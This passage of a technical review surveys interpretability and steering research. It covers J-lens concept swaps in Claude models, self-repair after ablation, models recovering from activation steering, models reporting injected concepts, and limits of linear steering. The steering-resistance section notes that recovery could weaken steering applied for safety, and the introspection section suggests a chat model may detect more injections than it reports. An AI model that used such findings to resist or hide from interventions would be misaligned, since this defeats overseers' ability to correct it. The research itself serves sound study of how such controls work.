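where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which finds the two amounts that fit $h$ best, and $\sigma$ exchanges them. Suppose that $v_{\text{spider}} = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_{\text{ant}} = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $h = (3.6, 0.8, 2)$. Then $h$ contains 3 units of spider, 1 unit of ant and a remainder of $(0, 0, 2)$. After the swap it contains 1 unit of spider and 3 of ant, which gives $(2.8, 2.4, 2)$. The remainder is unchanged, and the strength of the edit depends on how much of each concept was present. Any third concept whose direction overlaps with these two can still change,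 as it can with an ordinary steering vector.

In the simplest experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens showed "Soccer", and the model said "Soccer". Swapping the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction at every position changed the answer to "Rugby". This is weak evidence about reasoning, because the method selects directions for their effect on what the model says.

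The spider experiment is a better test. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model normally answers "8", and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to "6". Across 50 two-step questions with randomly chosen replacements from the same category, such swaps produced the answer that fit the replacement 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and in the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

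Among successful swaps in Sonnet 4.5, changing the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than changing the answer, which suggests that a later step turns the animal into a number. If swapping the animals instead changed the answer directly, because the spider vector contained a little of "8" and the ant vector a little of "6", it should work at the same depth as swapping the numbers.

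Arithmetic gives the clearest case. To calculate $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, a model can compute 21, then 42, then 49. Swapping 42 for 63 in Sonnet 4.5 made the top answer 70, which is $63 + 7$. Swapping 21 for 63 made the top answer 133, which is $63 \times 2 + 7$. The answer depended on which step 63 replaced, as expected if the model applies the remaining operations to the new value. Swapping the original 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to happen somewhere the J-lens doesn't reach.

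### One swap, several answers

If several later steps use the same representation of a country, one edit should change all of their answers. Swapping France for China changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) adds a question about the currency, and the answer changed to the yuan. The edit was the same for every question.

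Success varied greatly between types of concept, however. Gurnee and colleagues tried 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each. The intended answer ranked first in 76 of them, and in 101 when they doubled the strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded, but none of the 48 number-word swaps did. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept's J-lens vector was only weakly present before the edit. The model might process small numbers in some other way, or represent them along directions that don't match the vectors for number words. The France and China example is therefore close to the best case. The trials also counted only the top answer, so they didn't measure what else the swaps changed.

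### The J-space and the rest of a concept

J-lens vectors outnumber the stream's dimensions, so combining enough of them could reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of sums of a small number of J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, each scaled by a positive amount. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point in that set. This part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations beyond what random directions explained.

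They compare the J-space to a "global workspace", neuroscience's term for a small shared store whose contents are available to many processes in the brain. To test whether the J-space accounts for most of the swaps' effect, they built concept vectors without using the J-lens and split each into its J-space part and the rest. For the naming task, they took the activation just before the reply to "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. For two-step questions, they averaged activations over prompts that implied the same intermediate concept through different clues, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They then repeated the swaps with each part separately.

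| What they swapped | Naming an item: new item among the top five answers | Two-step question: new answer came first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the relevant J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The columns measure success differently, so the 88% and the 60% are not comparable. Within each column, the J-space part had much more effect than the rest, even though it made up only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance in the naming task and about 10–15% in the two-step questions. The rest of the vector had some effect on its own, especially on reasoning, but most of that effect disappeared when the J-space could not change (last row). Later layers had apparently used the rest of the vector to recompute the new concept and write it into the J-space.

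In the naming experiment, the researchers rescaled all the edits to the same size. A part with 6.5% of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the remaining 93.5%, so rescaling magnifies it almost fourfold relative to the rest. The comparison therefore shows that an edit of a given size has more effect inside the J-space than outside it, but not how much each part contributes at its natural size.

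The model's weights help explain this sensitivity. In the middle layers, the next MLP block amplified J-lens vectors roughly ten times as much as random directions. Some attention heads also specialise in copying these vectors between positions. Zeroing the 1% of heads that did this best reduced the rate at which the model could report an injected concept from 54% to 9%. Zeroing these heads changed the top next token at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2% for random heads. This amplification and copying make J-lens vectors effective for steering, but they also mean that a badly chosen vector can cause side effects in many ways.

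### What survives without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues next removed most of the J-space's contents by projecting out the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would affect its reasoning rather than just stop it from saying the answer.

When the ablation covered the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from near-perfect to near zero. Performance on Caesar ciphers, analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets and open trivia questions fell below that of the intact Haiku 4.5. Scores for sentiment, grammatical acceptability, multiple-choice knowledge questions and finding answers in a passage barely changed. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because it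 could read the intermediate results in its own text. After a milder ablation, the model's descriptions of experience were still fluent but more mechanical, whether it was describing itself or an imagined person.

Anthropic describes what survives as automatic processing, including the recall of simple facts. The drop on trivia questions fits that description poorly. The model kept its score on multiple-choice knowledge questions, where it only had to recognise the answer, but did worse on trivia, where it had to produce one. The format of the task may matter as much as whether it needs deliberate reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will depend on the J-space.

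Their swaps of single concepts give stronger evidence for the distinction. After the model read a passage in Spanish, swapping the concept "Spanish" for "French" made it identify the language as French and name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. It still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in both kinds of task, so a concept can be readable in the J-space without affecting the answer. But the swap applied only to the question, so the model could still attend to the unaltered Spanish passage when continuing it.

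Another experiment avoids this problem because the swap applied at every position. When the model had to state the length of a line of text, replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it only had to continue the text with line breaks at the right width, no count appeared in the J-lens and the same swap had no effect. Editing the J-space can therefore change what a model reports about a property without changing how it uses that property.

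### Concepts the lens cannot name

Each J-lens vector belongs to one token, so many concepts have no vector of their own. "Blackmail" appears only as the fragment "black", and swaps work much less well when a concept's name takes several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around this with a "template lens", which averages the activations just before a chosen word would appear and compares them with the averages for other words. When they swapped the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, the model's answer to a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* changed from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the vectors for the first fragments of the two names did not work. However, the template lens sometimes finds the final answer in layers where the model should still be computing an intermediate step.

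In roughly the first third of the network, J-lens readings are mostly noise. Either those layers contain no concepts in a form the model could put into words, or the averaged Jacobian can't read them so far from the output. A failed swap in an early layer is therefore not evidence that the concept is absent. Even in later layers, some readings make no sense to the researchers. The J-lens also produces only a list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear, but the list doesn't show how the model relates them.

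These limits don't undermine the successful swaps, but they weaken any claim about what the model is *not* computing. If the J-lens misses part of a concept, the comparison between the J-space and everything else may also wrongly count some of the model's workspace as outside the J-space.

### An outside review and a failed replication

Anthropic invited several outside experts to comment, including Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Nanda's review includes a replication of some findings on an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens computed from only 25 texts. In the review, Nanda considers the evidence strong that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and treats the J-lens as a useful but noisy approximation to that memory.

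According to the review, errors should matter more for interventions than for reading. A slightly wrong vector can still put the right word at the top of a list, but projecting it out leaves part of the concept behind, and adding it also adds the error. The review also discusses another possible explanation for two-step recall, in which a model combines a general "Frenchness" with the need for a capital to get "Paris", without identifying France as a separate step. The earlier effect of intermediate swaps in Claude is evidence against this. On some prompts in Qwen, however, swapping the intermediate concept worked about as well as swapping the answer, so this explanation may still hold for some questions or models.

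The replication also found vectors for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", which appeared when a sentence was ambiguous. Steering against them seemed to make it harder for Qwen to work out the context. This result is preliminary. Qwen has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, so the finding illustrates how much the J-lens depends on the model's vocabulary.

An independent attempt to make the J-lens work on GPT-2 failed. The J-lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's own next token in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This is weaker evidence against the J-lens than it seems, because the J-lens was also worse at predicting the next token through most of Claude's layers. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since a lens that predicts the output early can miss the intermediate steps.

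In GPT-2, the J-lens was also worse than the logit lens at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead. This result is harder to dismiss because the J-lens's average includes effects on later positions. In GPT-2 medium, the disadvantage generally grew with distance. The results depended on how the J-lens was fitted. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each text improved the typical rank of the correct token in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but the logit lens still did far better.

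The failure is a good reason to doubt that the J-lens is a better reading tool in very small models. It has little bearing on the spider and arithmetic experiments, because that experiment didn't test whether the lens could find an unstated concept or whether swapping one would change the answer. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether smaller models have a comparable workspace. Finding out would require swapping intermediate concepts in a small model that can already answer two-step questions.

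## How models compensate for an intervention

An intervention can have little effect even when it targets the right part of a model, because other parts may offset it. Later components can make up for one that a researcher has removed, within the same run. A steered model can also drift off topic for a few sentences and then return to the question while the steering continues. Some models can report that someone has altered their activations, although reporting a change doesn't undo it. These behaviours may be by-products of abilities that serve other purposes rather than a deliberate defence, since ordinary training doesn't expose models to this kind of interference.

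### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A few attention heads, which they called name movers, copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. After the researchers ablated these heads, other heads that had contributed little began to copy the name, and heads that normally lower its score lowered it less. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation when they ablated whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind model. They named it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The effect appeared even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and so teaches a network to cope with missing parts.

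Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation on ordinary text, one head at a time. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and compared two changes in the logit of the correct next token. One was the change in the head's direct effect (DE), which is what the head itself writes towards that token. The other was the change in the logit once later components had responded:

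$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit of "Mary", but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.6. Self-repair is then $-0.6 - (-2.0) = 1.4$. Someone who looked only at the ablation would credit the head with less than a third of what it adds in a normal run, and might rank it below a head that adds 0.8 and whose removal lowers the logit by the full 0.8.

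Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the later layers of several model families, but it was incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, self-repair could be close to zero on one token and exceed the head's entire direct effect on another, where removing the head improved the prediction.

### Repair without a reaction

Part of this repair requires no response from any component, only the usual rescaling before the unembedding, which divides the stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number $S'$, which enlarges every remaining contribution. If nothing else changes,

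$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If the logit of "Mary" is 14 and $S/S'$ is 1.05, the first term is 0.7 and the second is −2.1. The logit falls by 1.4 instead of 2.0, so rescaling alone offsets 0.6 of the drop. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though this figure is rough, partly because they capped each measurement between 0 and 100%. Zero ablation can exaggerate the effect because it tends to shorten the stream more than substituting an output from other text does.

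Repair can also come from neurons that normally cancel part of what the head writes. Suppose a neuron reads the head's 2.0 and subtracts 1.4. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.6, as before. But here the head's net effect was only 0.6 to begin with, so the ablation measures that effect correctly and understates only what the head writes directly. If the repair had come instead from a backup head that was inactive until the ablation, the first head's net effect would have been the full 2.0.

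Both mechanisms seem to exist. In Llama 7B, a single neuron often compensated for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect. In GPT-2 small's name task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of self-repair to two heads that normally lower the score of a name the model is already predicting. Other backup heads in the same task work differently.

To tell a reaction from a standing counterweight, one can weaken a signal gradually instead of deleting it. A component that waits for the signal to disappear should stay level at first and then respond. A counterweight should change in proportion from the start. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran this test on four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, which had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer.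 The researchers varied the signal $\lambda$ in these neurons from 1 (normal) through 0 (no difference between true and false) to −1 (the value for the opposite answer), and fitted the contribution of each later component as

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The neuron in the example above would have $\text{own} = 0$ and $\gamma = -1.4$. The same rule gives its contribution at every signal strength: −1.4 normally, −0.7 at half strength and 0 when the signal is gone. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted to the response at three strengths predicted the response at two others, with a typical error of 9% of the response's range. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

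Ahmad and colleagues also show that setting a neuron's activation to zero may not remove its signal. If a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart, the neutral value is the midpoint, 4. Setting the activation to 0 corresponds to $\lambda = -2$, which reverses the signal at twice its normal strength. In a study that uses zero ablation, the strength of the intervention therefore varies from prompt to prompt and is not set by the researchers.

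This is good evidence against a backup mechanism that switches on after damage, but it comes mostly from one task and one position in the text. The researchers also chose the 81 components for their links to words about truth and falsity. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's work. The results don't necessarily conflict, because reversing a signal doesn't have to shorten the residual stream vector.

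Within a single run, compensation seems to be a by-product of how the model normally works. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers improve a running guess about the next word, so a later head can do work that an earlier one left undone. The backup heads for names also copy names in other kinds of text, so they do more than compensate for damage. The repair also doesn't seem to be a general response to disturbance. In an image model, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablation with equally large changes unrelated to what the removed block had computed, and found that compensation depended on the content of the change, not its size. A component that did nothing on any ordinary text and became active only after damage would be evidence for a dedicated repair system. Resilience alone isn't enough, because a fact spread over many neurons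 can survive the loss of a few without any other neuron changing.

### Recovery while steering continues

A model that writes many tokens has another chance to recover, because it can read what it has already written. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain topics such as how to calculate a probability. They steered every generated token with an SAE feature for something unrelated, at a strength tuned for each feature so that first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100. In one reply, Llama 3.3 70B wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, broke off to say it had made a mistake, and then explained probability fairly well. Its second attempt still contained an irrelevant reference to Snell's law from optics.

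Llama 3.3 70B explicitly started again in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies, and the new attempt was better in about half of those, giving a successful recovery rate of 3.8%. The rate was below 1% in Llama 3.1 8B and in three Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The comparison included only one large model, so size, architecture and training could each explain the difference. The count leaves out replies that drifted back to the topic without explicitly starting again.

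None of 7,892 unsteered replies contained a restart, so steering caused the restarts. It could have done so through the altered activations or through the off-topic text they produced. McKenzie and colleagues removed the steering and had the same model continue from the opening of a steered, off-topic reply. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. The steered model restarted in 2–3% of comparable cases, and about half of those restarts succeeded. Reading off-topic text is evidently enough to trigger a restart, and steering makes the model less likely to restart and less likely to succeed when it does.

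The improvement after the restart is harder to explain, because the steering is still pushing the text off topic. On a separate relevance scale, steered text scored 8.7 with nothing before it and 30.4 after a clean, on-topic passage. The text the model wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5. The clean passage therefore accounts for a little under half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the model's own correction may give it better context than a generic passage, or that correcting itself may engage other internal mechanisms. Selection could also contribute, because the third score comes only from replies in which the model had corrected itself.

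There is some evidence that internal mechanisms contribute to recovery. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features that distinguished on-topic from off-topic replies. Setting them to zero reduced successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%. When similar random features were removed instead, the rate was 4.2%, and its difference from the original 3.8% could be due to chance. But about half of the 26 features were more active on text that was on topic, so they don't simply detect digression.

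A restart can also be little more than a stock phrase. Instructing Llama 3.3 70B to stop and correct itself if it went off topic raised its restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%, but each restart was about as likely to succeed as before. Training Llama 3.1 8B on artificial self-corrections gave a similar result. The simplest explanation for restarts is that models learn from varied text that people sometimes correct themselves after going off topic. Researchers could test whether a model responds to the steering itself by replacing the off-topic words with on-topic ones while the steering continues. A restart would then be hard to attribute to the text. Whatever the cause, the recovery could also weaken steering that people apply for safety.

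### Reports of injected concepts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) describes experiments, first released in October 2025, that tested whether models could report changes to their activations. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it and asked whether it detected one. In some trials, Lindsey added a vector for a concept such as "dust" to the residual stream. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept.

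Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, the publicly released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions whose answer was "no" did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often, so the vectors did not simply make the model more likely to agree. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

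The "yes" is more informative than the name, because adding a vector for dust would make almost any model more likely to write "dust". *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) supports this distinction. It repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, counting only coherent replies. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of trials and Llama 3.1 405B in up to 31.7%, but neither named the right concept in more than 14%. There were no false alarms in a few dozen trials without injection. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" about three quarters of the time, regardless of the injected concept. The model seems to detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

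Their controls also weaken the case for detection. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that it had received one. Even at one of the better layers, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It still reported an injection more often than it gave these absurd answers, so some of the effect remains, but questions more similar to the injection question revealed a bias that a simple yes-or-no control had missed.

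Other experiments suggest that a model can sometimes identify the injected concept too. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. With nine possible concepts, the model's answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the right one, a third of the maximum. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B, one of several models tested that also process images, could report an injected concept as a thought rather than something it had seen for 33% of concepts that had played no part in tuning the test. But Gemma was the only model in the relevant comparison that, when asked about its thoughts, named the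 concept more often than steering alone would cause it to.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises a more basic objection to Lindsey's design. Every injection also makes the model's state unusual, so a correct "yes" could mean that the model detected the injection or only that it detected something unusual. The researchers added trials without any injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often labelled these trials as injections. When manipulation of the prompt was offered as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish it from injection. This removes the main reason for thinking that the models' reports concern injection in particular, though it doesn't show that they lack any access to their internal states.

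*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced Gemma 3 27B's reports of injected concepts to features, called gates, that promote the answer "No". The gates are most active when there is no injection, and they weaken as the injected vector grows, even if its sign is reversed. Many earlier features, each sensitive to different changes, suppress the gates. Returning the gates to their normal values during an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%, but the model could still often name the concept when forced to begin its answer with "yes".

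The ability depends on how developers train the model after it has learned to predict text:

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports an injection when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Standard chat model | 10.8% | 0% |
| Chat model with its refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The first version only guesses whether there was an injection. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published each stage of training, false alarms disappeared only after preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two replies over the other. Preference data from any single subject area was enough to produce some real detection, so developers don't need to train for it on purpose. Removing the refusal direction greatly increased detection, which suggests that the standard model can detect more injections than it reports,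 perhaps because it has learned to deny having thoughts.

The ability to report an injection therefore also looks like a by-product of training, though its mechanism is more elaborate than rescaling or a standing counterweight. Whether it counts as introspection depends on what the gates respond to. Singh and colleagues point out that a rule that printed a warning whenever an activation became too large could detect injections without representing anything about the model's own state. Gemma's mechanism is less crude than that, because the length of the injected vector did not explain which concepts it detected. The evidence for introspection would be better if a model could distinguish an injected concept from one that the prompt made equally prominent, and if an internal signal tracked the difference and changed the report when researchers altered it.

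## Whether directions add and scale as steering assumes

Even if the model did not compensate for an intervention, steering would be predictable only if concepts add and scale as vectors do. The linear representation hypothesis makes two claims about this, which Hewitt quotes from a July 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic. "Composition as addition" means that the model represents two concepts together by the sum of their vectors, so informal feedback is represented by the vector for feedback plus the vector for informal writing. "Intensity as scaling" means that a concept's vector is longer when the concept is stronger or the model is more confident of it. For example, the Monday vector should be shorter when a text is ambiguous but probably about Monday.

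People who add two steering vectors to get two traits assume that the vectors' effects add, and those who raise the steering strength to get more of a trait assume that the effect scales with it.

### Some concepts or all of them

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguishes the weak hypothesis that models represent some concepts as directions from the strong hypothesis that they represent all concepts this way. The weak hypothesis has good support. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) list earlier work that found directions for the positions of pieces in the board game Othello, the truth of statements, latitude and longitude, and people's years of birth and death. The Golden Gate Bridge feature and the near-additive effects of groups of attention heads also fit the weak hypothesis. But much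 of this evidence comes from reading activations, and adding to a direction from which a city's latitude can be read won't necessarily make the model place the city farther north.

The strong form is much harder to defend. Smith gives the example of a chess model that could use a collection of small heuristics to know how knights move. No direction would then represent the rule, so steering would have none to add or scale. Braun and colleagues found that steering is unreliable when a behaviour has no coherent direction, which suggests that some behaviours do lack one. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that its title should have said "is wrong".

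### One direction for four tasks

Hewitt's November 2026 experiments test the two claims directly. The first trained one vector $v$ together with four strengths at which it should do four different things. In outline, training of this kind maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} \Big( \log p\,(y_i \mid x_i;\; h + \alpha_i v) \;-\; \lambda\, \text{KL}_i \Big)$$

where $y_i$ is a reply that shows task $i$, and the KL penalty discourages larger changes to the model's predictions than the task needs. One task was to write replies that another language model would judge negative in sentiment, for example about a weekly visit to the corner shop. Hewitt chose negative sentiment because ordinary replies are already slightly positive.

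At each of the four strengths, the vector steered only for the task matched to that strength. If scaling a vector controlled intensity, a larger strength would have produced more of the same behaviour. In the second experiment, two trained vectors each steered well for their own task. Their sum would have produced a mixture of the two if adding vectors combined their behaviours, but it steered for an unrelated third task.

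A few neurons are enough to show how this can happen. Let $r$ be the reading along $v$, and let three neurons together add

$$\text{ReLU}(r-1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(r-2) + \text{ReLU}(r-3)$$

to the score of some behaviour. The total is 0 when $r$ is 1, rises to 1 when $r$ is 2, and returns to 0 when $r$ is 3 or more. Three more neurons with higher thresholds could do the same for another behaviour at a reading of 5. Sums can fail in a similar way. If a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(r_1 + r_2 - 1)$, it stays silent when either reading is 1 and the other is 0, and fires when both are 1. It could then promote a third behaviour while suppressing the first two.

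Real models have hundreds of thousands of neurons, so it isn't surprising that an optimiser can find directions like these. The experiments show that a vector can steer well without standing for one concept. They don't show how often this happens with vectors that weren't trained for it. Ronge and colleagues' tennis feature, which produced soccer first and only then tennis, may be a mild example. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear and argues only against relying on that linearity.

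One could object that these vectors are unnatural, since an optimiser built them to break the hypothesis. Hewitt replies, as for trained vectors in general, by asking for a definition of naturalness, but allows that some definition might exclude the counterexamples. This seems a fair challenge to steering in practice, because people use whatever vector scores best and rarely check where it came from. It is a weaker challenge to the hypothesis as a description of the activations a model produces on ordinary text without intervention.

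### Days of the week on a circle

Engels and colleagues looked for concepts that need more than one dimension. They call a two-dimensional feature reducible if it can be rotated and shifted so that its two coordinates are either statistically independent, like latitude and longitude, or never active together, like breeds of dog. A circle is not reducible, because knowing a point's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions, and both coordinates are nonzero at most points.

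To find candidate irreducible features, Engels and colleagues grouped the decoder vectors of a sparse autoencoder by cosine similarity and plotted what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 small, one group arranged the days of the week in order around a circle, and others did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Of 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility. The researchers don't know why they found so few other groups they could interpret.

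They then tested whether models use the circles to solve problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of the 49 weekday problems and Llama 3 8B solved 29. The researchers moved the activation at "Monday" to another day's place on a fitted circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. GPT-2 also has the circle but solved only 8 of the 49 problems.

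A circle still lies in a flat, two-dimensional part of the activation space, and Engels and colleagues describe it as linear in that sense. But no fixed steering vector can move every day on the circle to the next. Suppose the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, about 51 degrees apart, with Monday at $(1, 0)$. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is then $(-0.38, 0.78)$. Adding it to Thursday, at $(-0.90, 0.43)$, gives $(-1.28, 1.22)$, which is far outside the circle and 18 degrees back towards Wednesday.

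Moving the activation in a straight line from Monday to Thursday also takes it near the centre, where the model represents no day strongly. At the halfway point, the activation is only 0.22 from the centre.

### Steering along a curve

In 2026 several groups tried steering along the curve instead. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations at layer 28 for each answer to questions like "What day is four days after Monday?" and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one average to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Probability passed through the neighbouring days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line. In some tasks, unrelated words became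 more probable near the line's midpoint than any of the possible answers.

To compare the paths, they measured how far each steered distribution $p$ was from the nearest distribution $q$ on a curve fitted to the model's ordinary outputs, using

$$d(p, q) = -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\, q_i}$$

which is 0 when the two are identical. Averaged over the path, the distances were:

| Task | Straight line | Curve |
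|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curved paths were about 2.8 times closer to ordinary outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. These activations lay closer to the fitted curve than a straight line did in all four tasks, though the match was weaker in the task involving ages.

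The straight and curved paths end in the same place, however, so following the curve doesn't help someone who only wants to replace Monday with Thursday. It helps only when the points in between matter, as in an example from *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026). A model was predicting numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, and the aim was to raise the mean to 500. Steering in a straight line towards the activations for a mean of 700 reached 500 on the way, but made the predicted numbers spread much too widely. Steering along the curve moved the mean while keeping the standard deviation close to 100.

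Wurgaft and colleagues' method needs labelled examples of every value and knowledge of their order, which are available for few behaviours. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) needs neither labelled averages nor a prescribed order. Its method reliably reached the intended answer on a standard set of four arithmetic tasks, and its paths were more natural than those of other methods when there were few possible answers. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied broader behavioural attributes. It compared the length of the shortest route between activations that stays near other activations with the straight-line distance. The ratio varied considerably between concepts, and the paper's curved method beat a linear one most clearly where the ratio was high. The linear method used the main directions of variation in the activations, so the result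 doesn't show whether a curve would also beat a well-trained steering vector.

### Seven spokes

A smooth curve through the activations for the seven days doesn't show that the model uses the points between them. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that it does, since "very early on Tuesday" shifted Mistral's activation towards Monday and "very late" shifted it towards Wednesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but they were at most about 6 degrees for clock times, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. When the model had to complete "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", steering halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a separate early–late direction, outside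 the circle's plane, changed it by one to two hours.

Steering around the circle at layer 2 also changed the output in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change between days. The steering looked smoother at layer 28, close to the output, where Wurgaft and colleagues had applied it. Gupta and colleagues then measured how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affected layer 28, for points inside, on and outside the circle. Sensitivity was lowest along seven spokes running outwards through the seven days. Part of this pattern comes from the scores of the weekday names. A concept with seven values may also be unusually prone to it, so colours or ages may not behave the same way.

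The spokes fit Olah's claims better than the circle seemed to. As a prompt moved from certainty about one day to "sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations moved inwards along a spoke. At an even split they were 21–27% closer to the centre, as expected if scaling represents intensity and an ambiguous Monday is a weaker one. The evidence for addition was mixed. Half of Monday plus half of Tuesday would lie between the two spokes, but most activations stayed near one or the other. In ordinary web text, however, the words before a weekday shifted the activations for all seven days by roughly the same vector. Subtracting that shared shift reduced the scatter of each day's activations from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, as expected if the model adds context and weekday together.

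Activations that are close to linear can have nonlinear effects. Moving steadily from one spoke to the next changes the activation proportionally, but the answer changes in jumps. Hewitt's vectors also depend on how later layers respond.

### States that no prompt produces

Steering along a curve is an attempt to keep activations near those the model produces without steering. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that ordinary steering almost surely yields an activation that no prompt could produce.

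The proof starts from the fact that a model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length has a finite number of possible prompts, which therefore produce isolated points in a continuous space. It assumes that the model's nonlinear functions are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them exactly around every point. GELU, a common choice, is analytic, but ReLU is not because it has a corner. The proof also assumes that the weights started from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian, and that training took a finite number of steps.

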